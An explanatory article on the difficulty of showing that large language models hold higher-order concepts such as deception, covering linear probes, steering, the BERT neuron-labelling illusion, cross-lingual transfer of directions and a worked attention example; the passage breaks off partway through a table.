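# Why it has been hard to draw firm conclusions about higher-order concepts inside large language models

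## What would it take to show that a language model has a concept?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. An automatic training process, rather than a developer writing rules, sets the billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody can read the result as they would read a program. Interpretability research tries to find out what the numbers correspond to, and much of this work looks for concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gathers reports of concepts found inside various models, including plurality, film-review sentiment, latitude, political leaning, honesty and deception.

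That survey presents plurality and deception as findings of the same kind, but they require different evidence. Anyone can use a grammar book to check whether a word is plural, whereas deception depends on what someone believes and intends, and sometimes that someone is the model itself. Evidence that would settle a claim about plurals can therefore be far from enough to settle one about deception.

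### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then revises these lists through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token, "in", into a probability for every token that could come next. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The model predicts the next token from that final list alone, so any relevant information from earlier in the prompt has to reach it before the prediction is made.

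An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token position. The residual stream is the running list at each position. Two kinds of component in each layer read from it and add their outputs to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the arithmetic.

Attention heads move information between positions. For the current position i, a head computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head then adds to the residual stream at i the quantity

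Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼW

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and W is a matrix of numbers learned in training. The table of all the weights aᵢⱼ is the head's attention map. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "bank", a word that might mean a lender. If "water", "mud" and "fish" came earlier in the passage, attention heads can bring that information to the position of "bank", and later layers then process it as a riverbank.

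The other component is a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Its hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function to get a value n, and adds n times its output vector back to the stream. Because heads and neurons all add to the stream, a researcher can split the final score for "Louisiana" into the amounts each contributed directly.

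Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers can't rely on the convenient assumption that each neuron represents one concept. Most recent work looks for concepts in something other than individual neurons.

### Concepts as directions

An activation h in Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction w in that space is also a list of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying h and w entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for how far h extends along w. If the score is high whenever the text involves plural subjects and low otherwise, w is a candidate for the model's representation of plurality. The idea predates transformers. In 2013, researchers working on earlier language models noticed that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting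 "woman" from "man", which suggested that one direction represented gender.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises this observation to say that models represent concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, two small open models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak version is hard to test, because finding a direction for a concept confirms it, but failing to find one does not count against it, since it does not claim that any particular concept is linear. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, two other open models, for example, researchers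 found a direction for common pairings such as country and capital but none for rarer ones such as company and chief executive.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is well defined only once researchers specify the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the test data. Their examples include two studies of "gender", one of which tested whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while the other tested for bias in sentences about nurses. The two studies may not have found the same thing. The theoretical arguments that training should produce linear structure cover only the last layer, while effects for sentiment, for example, peak in the middle layers. Use of the idea has grown despite these problems. The survey counts 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and a substantial fraction of the literature uses the hypothesis as a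 working assumption to justify its tools.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes the assumption of linear storage from that of linear access. A network might store concepts by adding directions together without each concept being recoverable by a simple weighted sum, because a network with more concepts than neurons has to let directions overlap (the superposition hypothesis).

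A direction that correlates with a concept may still have no effect on the model's output. Researchers test this by changing activations and checking whether the output changes. Ablation removes part of an activation, such as its component along one direction. Patching replaces an activation with the one the model computed for a different input. Steering adds a direction to an activation, at a chosen strength.

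### Grammatical number and deception

The word "concept" itself needs a definition. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as something with a set of characteristics that determine what falls under it. It informally defines a "high-level abstract concept" as one that implies broader abstractions covering many entities, and gives ambition, investigation, democracy and envy as examples. This definition is loose enough to include "furniture", which poses no special difficulty.

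What makes some concepts hard to study is a narrower matter. A higher-order concept, in the sense that matters for these disputes, is one whose instances share no fixed wording and depend on relations between a speaker, a text and the world. (Philosophers also use "higher-order" for concepts about concepts, as "virtue" applies to honesty and courage. That is a different sense, and concepts of that sort need not be hard to detect.)

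Deception is a clear case. A speaker deceives by trying to get someone to believe what the speaker takes to be false. A host who tells a guest, "The last train has gone," may have checked the timetable, may have misread it, or may be lying so that the guest stays the night. The sentence is the same in all three cases, but only the third is deception. A speaker can also deceive with a true statement. For example, a man who bought a car last week and thinks it is unreliable can truthfully tell a buyer that it has never broken down on him.

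Grammatical number is at the other end. It is only a little more than a surface property, which is one that a program could find by matching strings, such as whether a text contains the word "not". English marks number with a few cues, and where they mislead, as with "people" (plural, no -s) and "news" (singular, with an -s), the answer can be looked up in a dictionary.

In experiments, it is easier to check a text's words than its meaning. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, had a language model rewrite product reviews to add or remove a negation without changing the opinion. A word list could confirm that the negation had changed, but whether the opinion had stayed the same depended on the review's meaning, so Klein used two language models as judges. They both accepted 58% of the edits, and across the study's datasets their agreement with each other was only poor to moderate,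 even though opinion is easier to judge than intent.

### Four requirements

Before accepting a reported direction for plurality or deception, a reader would want to know that the concept is readable (someone can decode it from the activations), used (it affects what the model does), general (it holds across different kinds of text) and specific (it is this concept and not a related one that tends to occur with it). Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several differing lists of such criteria, and these four cover most of what those lists have in common.

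The easiest thing to show is that a concept can be read from a model's activations. Researchers usually do this with a layer probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the concept from the activations of one layer. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that on the loosest definition of representation, any internal state that correlates with something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. They distinguish carrying information from carrying it in a usable format. The output of the retina contains the identity of every object in view, but the brain must do much more processing before that identity is easy to read off. Similarly, a language model's activations are computed from the text, so a sufficiently powerful decoder may recover almost anything that was in the text. This is partly why researchers restrict themselves to simple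 linear probes. Even then, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes, a probe's success is harder to interpret than its users have tended to assume.

A model may not use the information that a probe can read from it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one standard check, which is to find the direction with a probe, remove it, and measure how much the model's performance changes. For grammatical number, Herrmann and Levinstein use the prompt "People", after which a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Changing the activation from plural to singular should reverse this. If it does not, the probe found information that this prediction does not depend on.

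A probe can also detect a more abstract concept through components that don't drive the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which components drive a probe's reading of a concept and which drive the model's output in two model families, and found that the two circuits (sets of connected components that carry out a task) did not overlap. A model reading a spy novel may well carry the information that a character is lying, but that would not show that this information governs whether the model's own next answer is honest.

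For belief and deception, it is hard to know what effect an intervention should have. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If the model relied on that representation and was trying to help, it might now recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella. A model trying to deceive would also rely on its beliefs, but it would give a different answer. Because output depends on both beliefs and aims, an experimenter who does not know the model's aims cannot say which change in output would count as confirmation.

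A measurement is general if it also works on text unlike the text that produced it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding defines representation relative to a task. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform the task, and they could in principle get it wrong. The last condition is needed to explain errors. If a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, some internal state must be mistaken. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that criteria tied to one task are too limited. A map of Toronto, for example, should help its owner get between any two points in the city, and a map that is good for only one walk explains very little.

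Results on grammar are somewhat encouraging. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on one kind of grammatical error and tested them on others. Excluding cases where training and test used the same kind of error lowered the share of successful probes by only about 4% on average at one region of the sentence and about 2% at another. Deception is a harder test because examples of it look so different in text. A direction that picks out liars in detective stories might miss the car seller, and testing only detective stories would not reveal this. Herrmann and Levinstein had already seen a similar problem with truth, where probes that worked on plain statements failed on statements containing "not".

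The remaining criterion is specificity, and Klein argues that ranking accuracy cannot establish it. Let T be 1 when a restaurant review praises the service and 0 when it does not, and let N be 1 when it praises the food and 0 when it does not. Compare two scores, s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N. The second score partly measures praise for the food, but it still gives 1 or 1.5 to every review that praises the service and 0 or 0.5 to the rest. Both scores therefore rank every review that praises the service above every review that does not, so no measure of ranking accuracy can distinguish them.

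Real probes behave like s₂ when two concepts are correlated in their training data. Klein trained probes on reviews in which opinions of food and service agreed nine times out of ten, then changed only the food opinion. Among the probes on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, that matched the best accuracy, the "service" score moved by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. When the two opinions were uncorrelated in the training data, the score from the most accurate probes moved by 2% to 28%. Researchers can therefore partly fix the problem if they have thought of the right neighbouring concept and can vary it on its own.

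For grammatical number, a researcher can do both. The property most likely to be confused with plural number is a final -s, and sentences about "people" and "news" separate the two, because "people" is plural without an -s and "news" is singular with one. Deception could be confused with many properties, including falsehood, fiction, tension, wrongdoing, and the presence of a character with a motive. It is also hard to vary intent alone. Turning the mistaken host into a lying one requires rewriting the surrounding story, which changes its tone and plot too. Steering does not solve this problem, because a direction that makes a model say false things when added to its activations might be a direction for fiction.

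Each of the four requirements can be met in principle. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a case in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. It reached its strongest values only when the bridge was present, which ruled out "bridge" and "famous landmark" as better labels. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described its own physical form as the bridge. These results are good evidence that the model meets all four requirements, though the test is easier here because everyone agrees which bridge is the Golden Gate.

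### Where the right answers come from

Each of these tests needs ground truth, an independent record of whether the concept was present. Grammar provides this for grammatical number, but for a concept like ambition, people have to agree on a definition and apply it. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated sentence pairs from shared templates, one ambitious ("I aim to reach a million followers this year") and one not. A language model then labelled the pairs, and the researchers refined its instructions until its labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time on at least 360 examples. This procedure is reasonable, but it records how people apply a definition of ambition to a sentence, and a word like "aim" may still reveal which sentence is the ambitious one.

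Deception in a story works similarly, since the writer can stipulate that the host is lying. No one can stipulate this for a model's own statements. Herrmann and Levinstein review the methods economists and philosophers use to elicit people's beliefs and find that they do not carry over to language models. For example, one can offer a person a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and infer which they think is more likely. A language model cannot collect the dollar and may have no use for it. Models now act as agents over long tasks, which provides more behaviour to observe than in 2024, but most behaviour still fits more than one combination of belief and aim. An experimenter can instruct a model to lie, but the label then records only that the model was told to lie.

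Researchers can fall back on testing statements that the model surely has right, such as settled facts about geography. However, Herrmann and Levinstein show that uncontroversial truths also tend to be easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, so a probe could be tracking any of these three properties. Disputed statements would help separate them, but nobody has a reliable set of correct answers for those.

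Researchers can inspect every number inside a language model, an advantage over studying people that Herrmann and Levinstein emphasize. But this access does not supply the missing record, because what those numbers mean is still in question.

### Human words for machine categories

Another possibility is that the model has no concept of deception, only something that overlaps with it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and expect that even the concepts they seem to share would differ on close inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a 2017 network whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches the human concept in other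 ways too. Hewitt and colleagues would rather mark the word as the machine's own version, as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways nobody has yet worked out.

Evidence from models not trained on language supports the premise. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms. Researchers recognised this method only after the model had learned it. Hewitt and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for such concepts, and they demonstrate this by training a model to learn a new word for a property such as response length while its other parameters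 stay fixed.

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) also warn that a researcher who sorts a model's internals by a category chosen in advance, and then reports finding that category there, may have found only the result of their own sorting. The risk is clearest when the search starts from a chosen concept, but it remains when the researcher first breaks the network into parts and names them afterwards, because the names still come from a human vocabulary.

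One reply is that a word can be useful without matching the model's concept perfectly. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, the label "deception" is useful if it lets an observer predict from activations when a model will contradict information it has been given, even if the machine's category includes spy novels and excludes white lies. Hewitt and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that existing words could probably describe any machine concept at sufficient length, but object that the descriptions would be too cumbersome to work with.

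The reply seems right, but it makes a label only as reliable as its record of prediction on the kinds of text where someone has checked. It also works better for grammatical number than for deception. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model learns a distinction only if it helps predict the next token. A model constantly has to choose between "is" and "are", and the correct choice follows the human category almost exactly, so training pushes the model's version of number towards ours. It is much less clear that predicting text requires a category with the boundaries of deception. A rougher category, for the sort of passage in which people tell lies, might do nearly as well.

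## How does the variety of language mislead a study?

Every test set has, to some degree, the same problem as testing for deception only on detective stories. People can lie, or do anything else with words, in endless ways, and a test set contains only a small and usually unrepresentative sample of them.

People make promises with "I promise", but also with "You have my word", "Consider it done" or "I'll be there at eight". A contract might use "The Supplier shall deliver the goods by 1 March", and French speakers use other phrases. One wording can also express several concepts. "I'll be there at eight" is a promise to a friend, a prediction to a colleague who asks about the traffic, and possibly a threat to someone who owes money. The contract sentence is a promise, but it is also written in a legal style and concerns commerce and the future, so a neuron that responds to it could be responding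 to any of these.

### A promise detector that detects something else

Suppose a neuron tracks only legal style. A researcher tests it on corpus A, which has 1,000 sentences, 100 of them promises. Most of these promises come from contracts, so 95 of them are in legal style, compared with 5 of the 900 other sentences. Corpus B also has 100 promises and 900 other sentences, but most of its promises come from private letters, and most of its sentences in legal style are definitions.

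| | A: legal style | A: other style | B: legal style | B: other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises (100) | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| Other sentences (900) | 5 | 895 | 95 | 805 |

Precision is the share of the sentences triggering the neuron that are promises, and recall is the share of the promises that trigger it. In corpus A the neuron fires on 100 sentences, and 95 of them are promises, so precision and recall are both 95%. Most readers would accept "promise neuron" as its name. In corpus B the same neuron again fires on 100 sentences, but only 5 are promises, and both figures fall to 5%. Picking 100 sentences at random would do better, since about 10 of them would be promises.

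Corpus A does contain evidence against labelling the neuron a promise detector. Ten of its sentences contain a promise or legal style but not both, and as a promise detector the neuron gets all ten wrong. But 10 errors in 1,000 sentences look like noise or mistakes in labelling the sentences. Reading examples would not help much either. Researchers often choose a neuron's label by reading the ten sentences that activate it most. If those ten were a random draw from the legal sentences in corpus A, there would be a 58% chance that all ten were promises.

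### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a problem of this kind in a real model. BERT is a 2018 language model from Google, trained to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages compiled for question answering, 203,736 from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels. For each sentence, they kept the last layer's activation for a special token at the start, which is often used as a summary of the whole sentence. They called each of the activation's 768 numbers a neuron, although strictly these are coordinates of the layer's output, not hidden units in a feed-forward network.

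Each of three text collections, taken alone, suggests a clear meaning for neuron 221, but the three meanings are unrelated. The Quora questions that most activated the neuron included three about the meaning of songs, by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with dates and reported events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940 and Everton's talks about a new stadium in June 2006. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

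To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set held the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, the ten that most activated a randomly chosen direction, or ten random sentences. Two annotators read each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. They noted any property of form (such as length) or content that at least three of the sentences shared. Their notes include "relationship advice", "population statistics", "Windows 8" and "flirtation".

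Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons (80%), 27 of the 33 from random directions (82%), and 4 of the 29 random sets (14%). Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. With samples this small, the match between 80% and 82% is only approximate, but the gap between either figure and 14% is too wide to be due to chance.

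The result for random directions is the most damaging, since nobody expects BERT to use a direction chosen at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain it mainly by the geometry of the activations. Sentences about similar things lie close together, so the sentences furthest out along any direction tend to be neighbours and to resemble each other. The four collections also lie in separate regions, which a simple linear classifier could tell apart with high accuracy, so the furthest sentences in one collection differ in kind from the furthest in another. A few unusual sentences added to the problem. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top activations of 56 neurons, and the most outlying 1% of Quora questions supplied 48% of all top activations in that collection. Yet the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most outlying 10%. The annotators may also have imagined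 some of the patterns, since one found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might arrange a concept. For a global concept, moving in a particular direction from any starting point leads to more and more sentences with the concept. For a dataset-level concept, this holds only in the region where one collection of sentences lies. A local concept is just a cluster; sentences about mathematics, for example, might sit together without any direction along which sentences become steadily more mathematical. In the worked example, the neuron's direction is a global direction for legal style and, within corpus A, also a dataset-level direction for promises.

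They looked for such directions using individual words as stand-ins for concepts. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from the lowest group to the highest. Chance alone would produce such a trend in 2/5!, or 1.7%, of neuron-word pairs. In single collections, 23% to 30% of pairs had a steady trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four collections.

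That 1.9% is more than chance would produce across four collections, although it is similar to the chance rate for one. About 1.6% of pairs rose in all four collections or fell in all four, whereas the single-collection figures would imply about 0.06% if the trends in different collections were unrelated. BERT therefore seems to have global directions, but most trends found in one collection do not extend to the other three. The words with the most trends across the neurons include "can", "is", "are" and "she", which suggests that global directions are more likely for pervasive grammatical features than for topics.

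BERT is small and old, and Bolukbasi and colleagues studied mainly its last layer. They left open whether current models behave the same way. But the statistical problem does not depend on the model, since corpus A would mislead a researcher about any network with a legal-style neuron.

Even a large collection of text may reveal only part of a neuron's range. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, searched for the input that would activate each of 924 BERT neurons most strongly, without requiring it to be a real word. These artificial inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word for each neuron. They conclude that naming a neuron after the word that activates it most does not faithfully describe what it encodes. That may be too strong, because a model in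 ordinary use receives only real tokens, so the higher activations may never matter. They also tested only single words, and longer texts might activate the neurons more strongly.

### From one language to another

Translation changes nearly all of the wording and keeps most of the meaning, so it offers a good test of whether a direction is general. The best recent result concerns negation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, wrote pairs of sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese that differ only in a negation, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". For each language, they averaged the difference between the two activations over N = 150 pairs:

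d = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁻ − hᵢ⁺)

where hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the negative sentence in pair i and hᵢ⁺ the activation for the positive one. They then asked six open models to translate other sentences, and added or subtracted a multiple of d while each model processed the sentence. An intervention succeeded if the translation gained or lost a negation, stayed in the right language and otherwise kept its content.

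The direction from English sentences worked in all four languages. Depending on the model and language, adding it negated 48% to 100% of translations and subtracting it removed the negation from 77% to 99%, while random directions typically had a 0% success rate. In the three models tested further, it also worked at least 85% of the time on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to find it. One direction, from French sentences in Llama-3.1-8B, did much worse. It removed the negation from 95% of French sentences but from only 43% of English, 49% of Chinese and 61% of Vietnamese ones, a gap that tests in French alone would not have shown.

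English "not", French "ne ... pas" and Vietnamese "không" are spelled differently, so these directions cannot depend on one spelling. They could still depend on something like a list of negation words in many languages. In Gemma-3-4B, the single feature that best controlled negation fired mainly on the negation words themselves. Nguyen and colleagues point to 44 Chinese sentences that the models translated without an explicit negation, using words such as "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of 68% of these, for example by producing "want" instead. This is evidence that the direction affects meaning rather than just deleting "not" from the output, but the Chinese originals did contain an explicit negation word that the model could have detected.

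Anthropic also found features common to English, French and Chinese in its Claude models. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found very similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers. They found the same arrangement when they left English out of the training data, so it does not depend on English as a common medium.

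A feature can appear in every language without having the same effect in each, or any effect. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that help to start a translation. They used four combinations of source, target and instruction language, one of which included no English. In all four, 22 features in Gemma 2 and 22 in Gemma 3 passed their selection tests. Only one feature in each model had the expected effect of improving translations when amplified and harming them when removed. Those two features then worked in nearly all of 23 language combinations. The other 21 in each model had effects that were small, inconsistent or in the wrong direction. A study that counted every recurring feature as part of a shared mechanism would therefore have overstated the mechanism's size more than twentyfold.

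The language researchers start with can also affect their results. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on English carried over to six other languages, including Japanese and Chinese, better than probes trained on other languages did. This may be because the models' training data contains so much English. If so, English is an unrepresentative starting point, and successful transfer from English is weaker evidence that a direction found in Hindi would also carry over to other languages.

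Negation and grammaticality are fairly close to the surface of a text. Results are less uniform for concepts that depend on the world. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 represents emotions in similar regions across datasets, languages and writing styles. Results for hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported, are mixed. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) put 772 questions to six models in English and in Arabic, and trained a small network to detect hallucinated answers from each model's internal activity. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a hallucinated answer above a sound one, so 50% is guessing. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English scored 78.0% on Arabic, as good as the 77.6% for one trained on Arabic. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, the detector trained on English scored only 43.3%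 on Arabic, against 78.9% for the one trained on Arabic. The questions were the same, so the failure came from the change of language and how Silma handles it.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) reports better transfer to Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians type. Probes trained on pure Hindi or pure English scored between 88% and 99% on the same kind of measure. But Singh made the Hinglish items by replacing some content words in the Hindi items with English ones from a dictionary. The Hindi probes had therefore already been trained on the same questions, which may be why they sometimes did better on Hinglish than probes trained on Hinglish itself. One of the three models also answered fewer than 1% of the Hindi and Hinglish questions correctly, so there were very few correct answers to detect.

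A change of format within one language can be as disruptive as a change of language. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, gave models lists of examples such as "hot → cold, big → small" and summed the outputs of the attention heads that contributed most to the right answer. Earlier researchers had often treated the resulting vector as the model's representation of a concept, here "antonym". Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal (almost unrelated in direction) when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. They then added the antonym vectors to Llama 3.1 70B as it completed "salty →". The vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French examples raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice examples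 mostly raised that of an opening bracket.

Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads by a different rule, looking for those whose outputs were similar for the same concept whatever the format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points in the three cases, though they generally steered the models less strongly. The top five heads under the two rules did not overlap in any of the four models. So an abstract representation of "antonym" exists, but the heads that contribute most to the output on a given prompt are tied to its format. One set of heads would meet the requirement that a concept be general, and another the requirement that the model use it. A study that tested these requirements separately could wrongly conclude that a single representation met both.

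### Averages over a mixed test set

Putting varied texts into one test set does not help if the researcher reports only the average. If the researcher pools corpora A and B, the legal-style neuron fires on 200 sentences, including 100 of the 200 promises. Precision and recall are both 50%, which suggests a mediocre promise detector, but these figures don't describe the neuron's behavior in either corpus.

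The same thing happens with interventions. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, gives two cases from its author's work. In the first, a feature seemed important for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The test sentences began with the two names in either order, and the feature was involved in only one of those orders. In the second, the average effect of a steering vector for support for gun rights grew smoothly with the vector's strength, but on a significant fraction of the prompts the vector pushed the model the other way.

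The note recommends reporting the spread of results as well as the mean. The spread shows that something varies but doesn't identify what, and a researcher who keeps trying different ways to subdivide the data will eventually find one that, by chance, seems to explain the variation. Averages can also hide the reason for a failure. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* compared six languages and found transfer between many pairs but not between some others. The comparison pooled all the kinds of grammatical error within each language, so it could not show which kinds were responsible for the failures.

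### What the remedies can and cannot rule out

Most researchers who cite the BERT result conclude, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) does, that one should choose the data carefully or confirm an explanation on several datasets. This would be enough in the worked example, where corpus B reveals the illusion at once, but not if corpus B also consisted of contracts. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, drew their prompts from The Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. They found that the prompts that most activated each neuron came from at least two parts of the collection, and most often from four. They acknowledge that the illusion could still arise for a neuron whose strongest activations all fall in one kind of text. Using varied prompts from The Pile would also fail to reveal a correlation that holds throughout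 the collection.

Matched pairs can control for a correlation only if someone has thought of it. To separate promising from legal style, a researcher could compare "The Supplier shall deliver the goods" with "The Supplier has delivered the goods". A legal-style neuron would respond to both. But the pair also differs in tense, so a neuron that tracks talk about the future could be mistaken for one that tracks promising. Pairs that look minimal to a reader may also not be minimal for the model. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that how much the set of active features changed did not match how much people thought the meaning had changed. Matched sentences also tend to be short and artificial, so they are another narrow sample. When Nguyen and colleagues moved to longer, more natural sentences, removing negation still worked well in most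 cases, but adding it in Llama-3.1-8B succeeded for only 58% to 86% of sentences, depending on the language.

Paraphrasing changes a text's wording while keeping its meaning. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports a search for features for five personality traits, using 500 pairs of texts per trait. Another model then paraphrased every text, and all five features still passed their thresholds. The thresholds were lenient, though. The openness feature fired on 208 of the paraphrased texts that showed the trait and on 113 of those that did not, so about a third of its responses were false alarms. Paraphrasing also keeps the topic, and often the tone. If a paraphrased contract still reads like a contract, it would not reveal that a neuron is responding to legal style.

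A cheap supplement is to measure how much the wording gives away. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) does this by training a classifier on short sequences of words alone, with no access to the model, and treating its score as the floor that a probe must beat. For one published test of whether a truth probe carries over to new statements, the floor was 0.50, no better than guessing, against 0.96 and 0.99 for the probe in two models. Shared wording therefore cannot explain that success, although a correlated concept with no fixed wording still could. (Truth probes have failed on other new data.)

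Holding out a whole genre is a harsher test. *Position* (2026) argues that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour when the data shift in a way that preserves the supposed mechanism but breaks the competing shortcuts. That is the right standard, but applying it requires knowing what the shortcuts are. Failure to transfer is also hard to interpret. Alansari and colleagues trained hallucination detectors for Phi-4-mini on each of two sets of Arabic questions. When tested on the second set, the detector trained on the first scored 71.8%, while the detector trained on the second scored only 57.0%. When tested on the first set, they scored 77.6% and 70.1% respectively. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the second set being harder and more ambiguous. A detector can therefore transfer badly because its training examples were poor, even if the model represents hallucination in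 the same way in both sets.

All of these remedies still use fairly ordinary text. In November 2026, after the interpretability company Goodfire had reported that most individual neurons are legible, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents the claim was based on. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the writer proposed testing stranger text, including gibberish, random patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, rare tokens that set off erratic behaviour, the system prompts that developers use to instruct a model, and text designed to make a model misbehave. The writer argues that because interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate unexpected behaviour, an explanation should predict what a model does in novel situations better than reading the prompt would.

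The request is fair, but failures on these texts would mean different things. Gibberish contains no promises, so a promise neuron should not activate on it. Nonsense such as "hereinafter the shall whereas Supplier" might well activate the legal-style neuron, which would be useful to know even if nobody writes that way. A random pattern may not correspond to any human concept. Adversarial text is different because an opponent chooses it. The 95% recall in corpus A depends on people continuing to write their promises in legal language, so anyone who wanted to get a promise past the detector could always write it in plain English.

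## What do attention maps reveal about meaning?

Researchers label a neuron based on text that activates it, so a poor choice of text can mislead them. An attention map seems easier to read because every row and column has a word attached. But if a head puts a large weight on "Labradoodle" when it updates the position of "dog", that weight alone does not show that the head connects a breed with its kind of animal.

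### A small map worked out by hand

To compute its weights, a head multiplies the residual stream at each position by two learned matrices. The first product is the position's query q (roughly, what the head looks for from there), and the second is its key k (what other positions can find it by). If each has d entries, the score sᵢⱼ and the weight aᵢⱼ are

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

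where the sum runs over every position l up to and including i. The second step is called the softmax.

Take the sentence "Poodles are dogs", with a marker in front of it that starts every text, and treat each word as one token. In a toy head with d = 1, queries and keys are single numbers:

| | Start marker | Poodles | are | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Key | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
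| Length of value vector | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

At "dogs" the query is 2, so the four scores are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 16.78, and dividing by that total gives the bottom row of the map:

| Current position | Start marker | Poodles | are | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1.00 | | | |
| Poodles | 0.50 | 0.50 | | |
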